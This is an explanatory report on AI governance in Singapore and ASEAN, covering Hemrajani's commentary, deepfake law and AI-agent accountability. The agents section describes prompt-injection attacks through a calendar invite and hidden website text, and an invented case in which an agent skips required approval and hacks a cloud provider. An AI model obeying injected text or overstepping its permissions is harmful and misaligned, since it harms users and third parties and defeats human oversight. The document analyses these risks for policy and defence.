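# Asha Hemrajani on AI governance in Singapore and ASEAN

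## Hemrajani's work and the AI rules of Singapore and ASEAN

Asha Hemrajani is a Senior Fellow at the Centre of Excellence for National Security, part of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a think tank and graduate school at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. She has a degree in electrical engineering. According to GovWare, a Singapore cybersecurity conference where she has spoken, she has worked in mobile telecommunications engineering, domain names and cybersecurity. She also sat on the board of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses.

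Hemrajani mostly writes short pieces. RSIS lists eleven commentaries between October 2022 and October 2025, on subjects including undersea cables, internet memes and the use of AI in nuclear decisions. It also lists two longer policy reports, a 2024 journal article on deepfakes and three op-eds, two of them co-written. In February 2025 she spoke at the ASEAN Future Forum on balancing innovation and regulation. But her published writing does not assess Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework or the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics by name. Both documents are background to her positions on deepfake law, AI agents and cyber cooperation in Southeast Asia.

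Both documents are soft law, meaning guidelines, principles and codes that a government asks organisations to follow without attaching a legal penalty. Binding regulation, by contrast, can be enforced by a court or regulator. Soft law is quick to write and easy to revise, which suits a technology that changes every few months, but the organisations that most need it can ignore it.

### How Singapore's framework works

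Singapore released the first edition of its Model AI Governance Framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019, and the second edition a year later. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) published the framework. Under the data protection statute, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency behind the national AI frameworks, also serves as the PDPC.

The second edition of PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) is for organisations in any sector that deploy AI at scale. It does not cover firms that merely update office software that happens to include AI. Its two main principles are that decisions involving AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should put human interests first. PDPC concedes that nobody can achieve perfect explainability, transparency or fairness, and most of the document is about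 procedure.

The procedure covers four areas. Internal governance sets out who inside a company answers for an AI system. PDPC's example is Mastercard, which scores each proposed AI project for risk and sends high-risk projects to a council of senior staff, while low-risk ones go straight to development. Operations management deals with data and models, including bias in training data and whether anyone can reproduce or audit a result. Stakeholder communication covers what to tell customers, employees and others. The fourth area is how much say a human should have in a decision, and other governments have found this one the most useful to copy.

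The changes in 2020 were mostly practical. PDPC added company examples to each section, gave more guidance on matching safeguards to risk, and published an accompanying self-assessment guide prepared with the World Economic Forum. It also clarified that an algorithm's workings should be audited only where necessary and at a regulator's request.

PDPC openly stated that the 2020 edition does not deal with legal liability for AI, AI technologies that fall into the wrong hands, or catastrophic failure after a cyberattack on an organisation that depends heavily on AI. These omissions are close to the three subjects Hemrajani later wrote about. PDPC called liability and misuse pertinent and pointed to a research centre at Singapore Management University's law school as a place to explore them. Still, a company could have followed every recommendation without learning who is liable when its system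 hurts someone.

### Choosing how much a human decides

PDPC distinguishes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the AI system only makes recommendations, and a person must approve one before it takes effect. With a human over the loop, the system runs while a person supervises and can take control, as a driver can change the route a satnav has planned. With a human out of the loop, the system acts alone and nobody can override it.

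To choose between them, an organisation estimates how likely a decision is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be, then places the use on a two-by-two grid. PDPC gives no formula and leaves each organisation and its sector to define and measure harm. It also suggests other considerations, such as whether the harm is physical, whether it is reversible, and whether human involvement is feasible.

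PDPC works through one case in full, an online shop that wants to automate its food recommendations from customers' browsing and purchase histories:

1. The commercial objective is efficiency.
2. The harm is a recommendation that does not meet the customer's needs.
3. Severity is low, because the customer still decides whether to buy.
4. Probability could be high or low, depending on how good the system is.
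5. Low severity settles the matter, so the shop can leave humans out of the loop, provided it reviews the choice regularly.

Probability does not affect the result here, which depends almost entirely on step 2. A shop that counted the steady promotion of alcohol to a heavy drinker as a harm would rate the severity higher, and might reach a different answer for the same software. PDPC acknowledges that the example is simple and invites organisations to try the method on harder cases. PDPC is even more tentative in a shorter leaflet, *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), where it concludes that the shop "could" consider the approach.

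A doctor might use AI to suggest diagnoses and treatments for an unfamiliar condition. The harm from a wrong diagnosis or treatment may be severe and sometimes irreversible. If the tool is usually right, the probability of harm is low, and the case falls in the high-severity, low-probability corner of the grid, for which PDPC gives no general answer. In its own example, PDPC keeps the human in the loop, and the doctor makes the final decision. The system also has to supply enough information, such as which factors it used and how it weighted them, for that decision to be informed rather than a formality.

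The severity of possible harm cannot always determine how much human involvement an AI system should have. PDPC notes that a human in the loop would be unfeasible in high-speed financial trading and impractical in driverless vehicles, where mistakes can do great harm. For safety-critical systems, it recommends that a person be able to take control, or that the system shut down safely where human control is impossible. Because a human in the loop is not always practical, the middle option, human over the loop, is common. Computer Weekly reported that DBS Bank used the grid for its anti-money-laundering model and put humans over the loop, which let the model make decisions about transactions under supervision.

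### The 2024 version and AI Verify

Generative AI made this design harder to apply. To use the grid, an organisation must know what decision its system is making. A company that builds on someone else's language model may know little about the training data and cannot list everything users will ask. Singapore responded with the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) from the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA had set up to develop testing tools with the open-source community. The framework incorporates the older guidance into one of its nine dimensions, "trusted development and deployment". The other eight are accountability, data, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance, safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good.

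The 2024 version also has a wider audience than the 2020 edition, which was a manual for companies. Much of it consists of suggestions to policymakers and the AI industry. It recommends that developers disclose basic safety information in a format like a food label, and that companies report incidents and pay outsiders to test their systems. Governments are looking at digital watermarks and cryptographic records of origin to help people tell where online content came from, but the Foundation cautions that these need the right context. It takes no side on copyright and recommends dialogue between the parties.

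The accountability section goes furthest beyond the earlier editions because it addresses liability, which PDPC had set aside. The Foundation proposes allocating responsibility in advance, according to how much control each party has. It bases this on cloud computing, where providers and customers already divide security responsibilities in writing. Because no such scheme will cover every harm, the Foundation also discusses remedies. Developers could indemnify their users, as several already do for copyright claims, and governments could update the law to make it easier for victims to prove damage. Another option it raises is no-fault insurance, which pays out regardless of who was to blame. These are ideas for study, and none of them gives an injured person a claim today. A further version, for AI agents, followed in 2026.

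AI Verify is the accompanying test kit. IMDA and PDPC launched it for pilot use in May 2022 and made the code public in June 2023. An update in May 2025 extended the framework to generative AI. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 106 checks under 11 principles, including 17 for safety, 15 for transparency and one for explainability. Many of the checks concern process. For example, one transparency check is whether the company has an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence for it is the policy document.

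Technical tests are a separate and smaller part of AI Verify. For traditional AI, which classifies or predicts, AI Verify Foundation (2024) lists three tests, covering explainability, fairness and robustness. For applications that run on language models, the tools measure performance on safety and capability benchmarks and automate red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke bad outputs. A customer who reads a good AI Verify report will therefore learn more about how a company manages its AI than about how the system will behave in the future.

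### What already binds AI users in Singapore

None of these documents overrides ordinary law. PDPC warns that adopting its framework does not excuse an organisation from existing statutes, and that finance, healthcare and legal services may have rules of their own. The Personal Data Protection Act 2012 applies to a company that feeds customer records into a model, whether or not the company adopts the framework. PDPC also says that following the framework helps an organisation demonstrate the accountability practices expected under the Act, so a company may have a legal reason to follow it even though it is not binding.

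In finance, the boundary between voluntary guidance and binding rules can blur. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates banks and insurers, published guidance in 2018 on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in AI. In November 2025 it consulted on broader guidelines for AI risk management, which would apply to all financial institutions. A law firm's summary, Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025), describes them as "supervisory expectations". The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives 7 October 2026 as the date of issue, with requirements on oversight and risk management taking effect in October 2027 and those on life-cycle controls a year later. Although they are called guidelines, a bank has to consider its relationship with the supervisor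 that wrote them. IMDA has no comparable power over an ordinary user of its AI frameworks.

The government may want more than this. In September 2026 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, compared the safeguards AI needs with those in aviation. CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows* (2026) presented this as a call for safeguards, while AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) used a stronger word, regulation. Three weeks later, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026), the government was studying additional protections as systems became more autonomous. It is too early to read these statements as a turn away from soft law, because safeguards can take the form of a statute, a licence condition or another voluntary framework.

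### The ASEAN Guide

The digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which then had ten member states, endorsed a regional guide to AI when they met in Singapore on 1–2 February 2024. According to a business bulletin from ASEAN (2024), six members had national AI policies at the time, and Singapore alone had 25 governance initiatives. The regional guide is much like Singapore's.

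In the Guide itself, ASEAN (2024) addresses organisations that design, develop or deploy traditional AI for commercial purposes, and excludes military and dual-use applications. Separate sections are for policymakers. Adoption is voluntary for companies and member states alike, and ASEAN stipulates that the Guide changes nobody's legal rights or obligations. It sets out seven principles:

- Transparency and explainability: people should know when AI is in use, and be able to understand how it reached a decision.
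- Fairness and equity: deployers should test for bias and correct it.
- Security and safety, which covers both attacks on the system and accidents that it causes.
- Human-centricity: AI should benefit people, and should not manipulate them into choices against their interests.
- Privacy and data governance, in line with national data protection laws.
- Accountability and integrity: deployers answer for the decisions their systems make.
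- Robustness and reliability: a system should cope with errors and unexpected inputs.

The part on how organisations should apply these principles comes largely from Singapore. It uses Singapore's four areas and their headings, with some of the descriptions copied word for word. It also includes Singapore's grid of probability and severity and its three levels of human involvement. ASEAN acknowledges that it adapted its risk assessment template from PDPC's self-assessment guide. Two of the six case studies are about Singapore government bodies. ASEAN also drew on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and on EU ethics guidelines.

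ASEAN added a request that companies consider differences in culture and digital maturity across the region. It also added a warning about automation bias, in which a person who has approved hundreds of correct outputs stops checking and approves a wrong one. This is a serious problem for any rule that depends on a human in the loop. ASEAN's remedy is for the person to take the time to make a real assessment, which is sensible but may be hard to keep up in a busy clinic.

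Another of ASEAN's additions, which sorts uses into minimal, medium and high risk, works less well. It defines high risk as high severity "and/or" high probability of harm. Taken literally, this definition would class a shopping recommender that is often wrong as high risk and require tight human control, even though its mistakes are trivial. ASEAN presumably did not intend this, since elsewhere the Guide uses recommendation algorithms as its example of a system that can run with humans out of the loop. The inconsistency does little damage in a voluntary document, but a regulator would have to fix the definition before putting it into a statute.

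Under the recommendations, national governments should build capacity by training workers, supporting start-ups, funding research, promoting testing tools such as AI Verify, and educating the public. None of the five recommendations is to pass an AI law. At the regional level, ASEAN proposed a working group on AI governance with members from each state, a collection of case studies, and an adaptation of the Guide to cover generative AI.

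### The 2025 expansion

The adaptation was published in January 2025, about seven months after Singapore's generative AI framework, and makes recommendations in the same nine areas. ASEAN (2025) discusses six risks named in the original Guide: plausible mistakes that users take for human understanding, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, infringement of intellectual property, leaks of private data, and embedded bias. The original Guide was mainly for organisations, while the expanded Guide is for policymakers acting together at ASEAN level and expressly leaves out recommendations to national governments.

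The proposals are therefore cautious, and appear under the heading "areas for ASEAN to explore". ASEAN could agree on what counts as an AI incident and how to report one. It could also develop tests in the region's own languages, which would be valuable because benchmarks built around English are a poor guide to how a model performs in Khmer or Lao. The security suggestions include sharing good practice on bug bounties, which reward people who find and report flaws.

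In its accountability section, ASEAN kept Singapore's idea of shared responsibility and proposed forums that could lead to a voluntary framework. It left out Singapore's discussion of what happens after harm has occurred, which covered indemnities, insurance and changes to liability law, perhaps because the drafters thought compensation was a matter for national courts. The regional text therefore offers less to an injured user than Singapore's does.

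ASEAN comes closer to asking for enforceable rules on deepfakes. It acknowledges that people can alter watermarks and strip identifying data from files, and concludes that policies and enforcement measures should accompany the technology. It does not specify which measures, and limits its own role to helping members share what they learn.

The expansion also briefly covers frontier risks, meaning dangers from highly advanced systems, such as help with biological weapons or the pursuit of goals that harm people. ASEAN reported a broad consensus that the technology of the day could not escape human control, and left such risks for future consideration. That judgement was soon out of date, at least in Singapore, where the government gave growing autonomy as the reason for its October 2026 study.

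How much this changes what companies do depends on the member states. Kao (2025), in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, speaking as ASEAN's Secretary-General, called the Guide a "baseline standard", but it is a weak one because nobody has to meet it. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* noted that the Guide's effectiveness will depend on how far governments draw on it when they write their own strategies. Members have so far taken different approaches, "albeit at a cost", in the words of the Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach*, and whether the region needs binding rules is disputed. Singapore will have a chance to narrow these differences as ASEAN chair, and Goh (2026), in *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair*, reported that it intends to use the position to align the region's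 approaches to AI governance.

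## Deepfakes and the case for new law

A deepfake is content, most often video, made or altered with deep learning so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. In *China's New Legislation on Deepfakes* (2023), an article for The Diplomat, a magazine about the Asia-Pacific, Hemrajani asked whether the rest of Asia should follow China in regulating deepfakes. China's rules had come into force two months earlier, on 10 January 2023.

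Hemrajani saw a "genuine need" to label synthetic content, but she did not recommend copying China's law, at least not yet. She wanted governments to start with public education and technical measures and to watch how the law worked in practice. Further legislation could come later.

### China's rules as she describes them

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, calls the technology "deep synthesis" and includes text and audio as well as images and video. Hemrajani describes duties on both the companies that offer generation services and the people who use them:

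- Nobody may produce a deepfake without consent.
- Any content made with an AI system must carry a visible watermark.
- Providers must authenticate their users, which makes it possible to verify who created a video.
- Providers must evaluate and verify their algorithms.
- Providers must give people who see the content a way to send feedback.

She considered this far more comprehensive than anything in the West. Several US states had banned deepfakes, but only those about elections or pornography, and the EU was still negotiating its AI Act.

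Her summary is stricter than the law in two ways. The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) only require providers to prompt users to get consent from the person whose face or voice they are editing. Visible labels are compulsory only for services that might mislead the public, such as face swapping and voice imitation. Other services just have to give users a way to add one. All synthetic content must also carry a second mark that does not interfere with its use, and nobody may delete or hide the label or the mark.

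The difference matters to a government considering copying the rules. A duty to label everything made with AI would now cover much ordinary writing and photo editing, and people would probably learn to ignore the labels. Requiring labels only on content that might mislead is more useful, but someone has to judge what is misleading.

In other respects the law goes further than her summary suggests. Providers must check each user's real identity, for instance by phone number or identity card, and refuse publishing services to anyone they have not verified. They must review what users put in and what comes out, and report illegal content to the authorities. Neither users nor providers may use the technology to spread fake news or harm the nation's image.

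### The gap she finds in existing law

Hemrajani's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Deepfakes are easy to make and will keep improving. Anyone can use an app or hire a freelancer, and the harmful uses include fraud, identity theft, fake pornography and election manipulation.
2. Singapore can already act against many of these. The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) covers false statements of fact that people communicate in Singapore over the internet, so it would deter the use of deepfakes to manipulate an election. The Personal Data Protection Act governs how organisations collect, use and disclose personal data. It is also a crime to impersonate a public servant or to cheat by impersonation.
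3. These laws apply only once someone distributes the deepfake. They cannot prevent its production.
4. Viewers therefore need labels that tell them when content is synthetic. Labels would also leave room for harmless uses such as satire.
5. The alternatives are worse. A total ban would be hard to enforce and would stop good uses, and detectors are unreliable.
6. Asian governments should start with a policy that they can scale up, combining social and technical measures, and move later to legislation on AI-generated content in general.

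Step 3 is a little too strong. As Hemrajani notes, the data protection law covers the collection and use of personal data as well as its disclosure, so a company that feeds someone's photographs into a face-swapping tool may break the law before publishing anything. But the Act does not bind individuals acting in a personal capacity, so the gap remains when people use such tools privately.

POFMA has another gap, which she does not discuss. The National University of Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy pointed out in July 2026 that the law cannot be used against deepfakes that make no factual claim, even when they could harm society. POFMA lets the government take down or block falsehoods that undermine the public interest. A degrading clip of a private person might neither make a false claim nor undermine the public interest.

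The argument is weakest in the move from step 3 to step 4. Labelling a video as fake helps if the harm comes from viewers believing it. But fake pornography, which Hemrajani lists among the misuses that worry her, can humiliate the person shown even when everyone knows it is fake. China's consent rule is closer to what those victims need, yet she gives it little weight in her recommendations for Asia.

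Singapore's Penal Code criminalises some acts involving doctored photos. But a later article in The Diplomat (2024) described how hard it can be for survivors to use the law when they do not know who made the images, or when the images have spread through a large online community or across borders. A label would not have helped them either. Scams are also hard to address with labels, because fraudsters have every reason to remove the label or use a tool that never adds one. If honest makers label their work and fraudsters do not, viewers may even come to trust unlabelled fakes more.

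### Porous borders

Hemrajani gives two reasons against banning deepfakes. First, countries like Singapore have "porous data borders", so deepfakes would still flow in from abroad. Second, deepfakes have good uses, such as helping people with physical disabilities.

The first reason also counts against compulsory labels. Singapore could require local companies to label what their tools produce, but a person in Singapore could still make an unlabelled video with a foreign service or a model downloaded to a home computer. Hemrajani makes a similar point about the United States, where a state's ban doesn't help a victim if the creator lives outside its jurisdiction, but she does not apply it to labels. The law firm TSMP's *Tackling the Deepfake Outbreak* calls deepfakes a "borderless problem" and concludes that countries need to agree on laws and cooperate in enforcing them.

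Hemrajani's preference for labels over a ban can still hold despite the border argument. If a rule covers only the largest services, labelling still informs many viewers and barely burdens honest users, while a ban takes a useful tool away from honest people and leaves it with dishonest ones. But then the case for labels rests on the good uses of deepfakes, and the border argument adds little to it.

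The other alternative she considered was deepfake detectors, such as Intel's FakeCatcher. Governments could make social media platforms run these tools and mark the fakes they found. She objected that each platform would probably detect and categorise deepfakes by its own standards, which would confuse people. She also cited research in which small changes to every frame of a video fooled the detectors.

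China has since adopted something close to this option. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, require a visible label on content that might mislead and a hidden one in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it. Platforms must then check what people upload:

- If the metadata identifies the content as synthetic, the platform labels it as synthetic.
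- If the metadata contains no such label but the uploader declares the content synthetic, the platform warns that it might be.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI generation, it marks the content as suspected synthetic content.

This moves part of the work from where someone makes a deepfake to where others see it. A video made with a foreign tool can now get a label when someone posts it on a Chinese platform, which partly solves the border problem. China also answered part of Hemrajani's worry about consistency. Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* (2025) reported that a mandatory national standard on labelling methods accompanied the Measures.

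Her worry about evasion still holds, because a person who uses a foreign tool, strips the metadata, declares nothing and gets past the platform's detector will post an unlabelled deepfake. The Measures also allow a provider to supply content without a visible label if a user asks for it, as long as the provider explains the user's duty to label and keeps the relevant logs for at least six months. So China relies partly on tracing people afterwards, which depends on the real-name checks.

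There is some evidence that companies are complying. Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) named DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, SenseTime, Douyin and Xiaohongshu among the companies that had introduced measures such as watermarks, disclaimers and detection tools. Zhipu's chatbot displayed an "AI-generated" notice, and text copied from it included a disclaimer. This is good evidence that large companies can add labels at scale. It doesn't show whether fewer people fall for deepfakes as a result, which matters more to a government deciding whether to adopt similar rules.

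Hemrajani had asked governments to watch for this sort of experience. When the first rules came in, Graham Webster, who runs a Stanford project on Chinese digital policy, similarly said that the world could learn from China's early attempt despite the country's different political system (Mollman, 2023, *Should A.I.-generated deepfakes be labeled?*).

Singapore would find the platform duty harder to copy, because China's main platforms are domestic companies and people in Singapore mostly use foreign ones. Singapore does have some ability to act at the border, as it does against scams. *Deepfakes and the Crisis of Credibility*, from the government technology agency GovTech, reports that a system called SATIS disrupts 20,000 malicious websites a month, most of them within ten minutes of detection, and that the police block the sites so that people in Singapore cannot reach them. Deepfakes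 would be harder to block this way, because they may be jokes or frauds and people copy them from one app to another, while a fake bank page is malicious by design and sits at one address.

The EU was the other example Hemrajani wanted Asia to follow. When she wrote, legislators were still arguing over how to define a deepfake. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as The Straits Times' *Singapore's twin engine approach to AI regulation* (2024) noted. The Act requires companies that build generators to mark the output in machine-readable form, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. As adopted, it set these duties to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies with generators already on the market more time to add the marks.

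### The free-speech objection

Hemrajani reports one objection of principle, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. The EFF was concerned that stricter deepfake laws would restrict free expression. According to her summary, it thought existing laws on libel, fraud and fake news should be enough to deal with abuses.

Hemrajani replies that labelling is necessary despite these misgivings, because it would stop viewers from being fooled while allowing the safe use of deepfakes in comedy and satire. As a defence of labels alone, this is fairly persuasive. A comedian who has to put "made with AI" in the corner of a sketch can still publish it, although the joke may suffer. The EU Act partly addresses this by letting evidently satirical or artistic works disclose the use of AI in a way that does not spoil them.

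But the Chinese rules contain much more than labels, which are the only part she defends in her reply. A satirist who must give an identity card number before making a video of a politician has good reason to hesitate, whether or not the video must be labelled. The ban on harming the nation's image is worse, because it could cover the satire. Hemrajani observes that the rules are unsurprising given China's long history of strict control over the internet, but she does not say which of them a more open country should leave out. Her reasoning supports keeping the labels, but such a country would need a separate argument for user authentication.

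### What Singapore did

Hemrajani made the argument above in 2023, before Singapore passed any law aimed at deepfakes. She returned to the subject in *Navigating the Deepfakes Dilemma* (2024), an article on trends, threats and mitigation for the Home Team Journal, whose readers work in Singapore's home affairs agencies.

The government's general approach has been to use existing law and update it where it falls short. Yeong Zee Kin, the chief executive of the Singapore Academy of Law, explained in The Straits Times that this approach assumes AI is merely a tool, so misinformation law applies equally to an image altered by hand and to a deepfake. Teo, the digital minister, had recently said there were no immediate plans for an overarching AI law. If AI is only a tool, there is little reason to regulate the making of a deepfake separately from its use, and the gap Hemrajani describes looks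 less serious. She would presumably reply that fakes have become easier to produce.

Elections were the first exception. Iau's *Singapore seeks to fight deepfakes in elections with new laws* describes a proposal to let candidates flag deepfakes of themselves, and Parliament passed the law in October 2024. During an election period, it bans publishing digitally generated or manipulated election advertising that realistically misrepresents what a candidate said or did, whether it was made with AI or ordinary editing software. According to Marketing-Interactive (2025), a trade publication, a misrepresented candidate can make a formal declaration and ask the Returning Officer, who runs the election, to review the content.

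The rules first applied at the 2025 general election. Teo said afterwards that Singapore had largely avoided a spike in malicious deepfakes, as Marketing-Interactive reported. The ban may have helped, but a single nine-day campaign is weak evidence, and perhaps few people would have tried to spread such deepfakes anyway. The ban also protects only candidates, so it did not cover Halimah Yacob, a former president who filed a police report over a deepfake in which she appeared to criticise the government.

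In November 2025, Parliament passed a broader law, the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act. It provides for a commission that can order the removal of harmful material, including fake material about a person, and it lets victims sue those responsible. For someone whose face appears in a pornographic video, this is a better remedy than a label. Like the election ban, though, it takes effect only after publication. *Deepfakes in Singapore* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Withers, puts legal recourse after the initial crisis, once the company has contained the content and preserved the evidence.

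Singapore has also done much of what Hemrajani recommended as a first step. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) uses commercial and in-house detectors, despite the weaknesses she described. The government also set up a Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety, and she spoke at its forum in May 2024. The National Library Board teaches people to check sources, and the Ministry of Home Affairs ran a campaign about deepfake videos before the 2025 election. MDDI's *Threat assessment of coordinated deepfake or synthetic media campaigns that target Singapore* called the ministry's technical efforts "extensive but not enough" and asked citizens to be vigilant as well.

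## AI agents and who answers for the harm they do

An AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions with limited human direction, can do damage that nobody chose, unlike a deepfake, which someone chooses to make even if the police never find out who. Hemrajani and Monteiro (2025) discuss this problem in *Who's Accountable When AI Agents Go Rogue?*, a short commentary for the Singapore newspaper The Business Times that RSIS republished. Ian Monteiro runs Image Engine, which organises the GovWare security conference, so he has a commercial interest in companies worrying about agents.

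### What Hemrajani and Monteiro argue

Hemrajani and Monteiro begin with an experiment from earlier in 2025. Security researchers hid instructions in a calendar invitation, and an AI assistant that processed it made lights flicker, opened shutters and accessed files without the user's consent. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its owner's commands and a stranger's text in the same form and can follow the stranger's text as if it were a command. They conclude that AI systems are targets as well as tools for attackers. Whoever hijacks an agent gains its access, so the most useful agents are also the most attractive targets.

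Second, they argue that autonomy comes in degrees. A company that treats a basic automation script like a self-directing system will put its controls in the wrong places, so safeguards should match how much the system decides for itself.

Third, they expect legal and ethical gaps to persist, and adversaries to exploit them, if the boundaries of responsibility are unclear. They want boards, chief information security officers and regulators to have "shared accountability models" that reflect how agents actually work.

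The practical advice is mainly for operators of critical infrastructure, where one compromised agent could cause a chain of failures. These operators should block risky requests, prevent data leaks and look for unauthorised agents. They should also govern their non-human identities, the accounts and credentials that software uses to act. An employee logs in with a password, and an agent needs some equivalent before it can open a database or pay a bill. Hemrajani and Monteiro ask for access control, guardrails and traceability for these identities, but do not explain these controls.

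Suppose a firm automates its office purchasing in two ways. A fixed script orders ten boxes of paper from one supplier whenever stock runs low. An agent has the broader job of keeping the office supplied at the lowest cost, so it searches the web, compares sellers and pays with a company card.

- Access control limits what each account can reach. The script needs one supplier's order page. The agent needs the web and the card, but it has no use for payroll records, and the card can have a monthly limit.
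- Guardrails check behaviour as it happens. The script can only place one kind of order, so it hardly needs any. For the agent, the firm could hold every payment to a new seller until a manager approves it.
- Traceability means keeping a record of who did what. If the agent borrows a manager's login, the log will show that the manager bought the goods. If it has its own identity, the log can show both the agent and the person it was acting for.

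Suppose a seller the firm already uses hides text on its website telling the agent to buy forty office chairs. With good logs, the firm can find the orders, the account and the page with the hidden text. But it still won't know whether it has to bear the cost or can recover it from the seller, the company that built the agent or the developer of the underlying model.

Hemrajani and Monteiro ask who should bear responsibility in such cases, but they give no rule for dividing it. They also do not say whether companies should adopt the three controls voluntarily or the law should require them. They mention regulators, which suggests some official role, though regulators can also take part in voluntary schemes.

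### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore published detailed guidance three months later, in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) described it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world and emphasised that humans are ultimately accountable. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), came out in May and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. It is voluntary, like the earlier frameworks. It overlaps a good deal with Hemrajani and Monteiro's commentary, but the shared ideas were already common among security specialists, and there is no sign that IMDA took them from the commentary.

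Both documents tie safeguards to autonomy, but IMDA also considers the agent's "action-space", the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, along with how sensitive the data is, how much error the task can tolerate and whether anyone can undo the action. This improves on using autonomy alone, which would rank an agent with full discretion over booking meeting rooms as riskier than a fixed script that deletes old customer records, even though the agent is nearly harmless and one bug in the script could do a lot of damage.

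One of IMDA's case studies shows how this can work. Dayos, a Singapore automation company, scored its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step:

- For 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
- For 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it.
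- The remaining 10% includes security changes, and the agent doesn't touch these.

IMDA is much more specific about identity than the commentary is. It says each agent should have its own verifiable identity, tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, and a central register should list every agent. Permissions should be narrow and temporary, and should never exceed those of the person who grants them. IMDA admits that today's identity systems handle this badly. Their designers assumed one account per person, but an agent may act for several people with different permissions, or create further agents to do parts of its job.

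For guardrails, IMDA recommends limits that software enforces over instructions in a prompt, which a model can ignore. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, applied this to payroll. Its human resources director issues the agent a credential for each monthly run that caps the total bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the credential's terms. The agent never receives salaries or account numbers, so an attacker can't trick it into revealing them.

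IMDA recommends logging an agent's actions and decisions so that they can be traced, but it cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. A log can therefore show what an agent did without reliably showing why.

The framework also contains something like the shared accountability model that Hemrajani and Monteiro wanted, at least inside a company. Leaders, including the board, set the goals and permitted uses. Product teams build, test and monitor the agent, security teams set baseline protections and try to break them, and users follow the rules and report problems. This division of labour does not include regulators. For outside suppliers, IMDA tells companies to set out obligations in a contract, and to reconsider the project if the contract leaves too much risk.

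IMDA is also more sceptical about human approval. It considers continuous oversight of every agent impractical at scale, and recommends reserving approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Companies should watch for automation bias by tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to decide. But reviewers may approve everything quickly because the agent makes few mistakes, so a company would need to insert deliberate errors to test whether they are checking carefully.

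In *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo (2026) called the government's framework "not a complete solution" in February and said she wanted to move from reactive regulation to "proactive preparation". Her plan relies on better tests, eventual standards, and independent firms that attest to an agent's safety. Law firms' advice may give the framework some practical force. Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* advises organisations to check their agents against it and update their policies.

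### Who pays

Another IMDA document, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), comes closer to the question in the commentary's title. The agency convened more than 20 people for it from law firms, universities, government and industry, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. They discussed civil claims, mostly under Singapore law, and made no policy recommendations.

Most of the group thought that existing law, especially contract and negligence, could deal with many cases. Contracts work well when the parties can foresee the problem. If a company's agent buys goods all week and a person reviews the purchases only on Friday, the company can negotiate a right to cancel within seven days, which would cover the case of the forty chairs. But a contract usually binds only the people who signed it, and a powerful supplier can use one to disclaim nearly all liability.

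Courts have some experience with automated contracts. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a glitch at a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led an algorithm to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The court considered what the algorithm's programmer knew when writing the program, and upheld the trades because the programmer had not known of any mistake. A minority would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have seen the trades as an error. It is unclear how the majority's test would apply to an AI agent, which may do things its programmer never considered.

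Negligence is the main route for a victim who has no contract. The group tested it on an invented case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y and tells it to ask her before any high-impact action. She instructs it to sign her up for a popular class at midnight, but the document with her details is on a cloud service that is down for maintenance. Alice is asleep, so the agent hacks into the cloud provider, causing further downtime and exposing other customers' data. The provider and those customers would have to get past several obstacles:

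1. They must show that someone owed them a duty of care. Company Y could foresee that a faulty agent might hurt people, but a court may find its relationship with these victims too distant.
2. They must show that someone fell below a reasonable standard. The group looked at what each party controlled. The model developer could train the model to follow instructions, Y could test the agent and build in approval steps, and Alice could write careful prompts, as she did. Perhaps everyone acted reasonably.
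3. They must prove that the failure caused the loss. The agent's written reasoning indicates that it would normally have consulted Alice and decided against it because she was asleep, but that reasoning may be unreliable.
4. They must show that the type of loss was foreseeable. Hacking seems a long way from booking a class. On the other hand, the law generally asks whether someone could foresee the type of harm, and ignores the exact way it came about.

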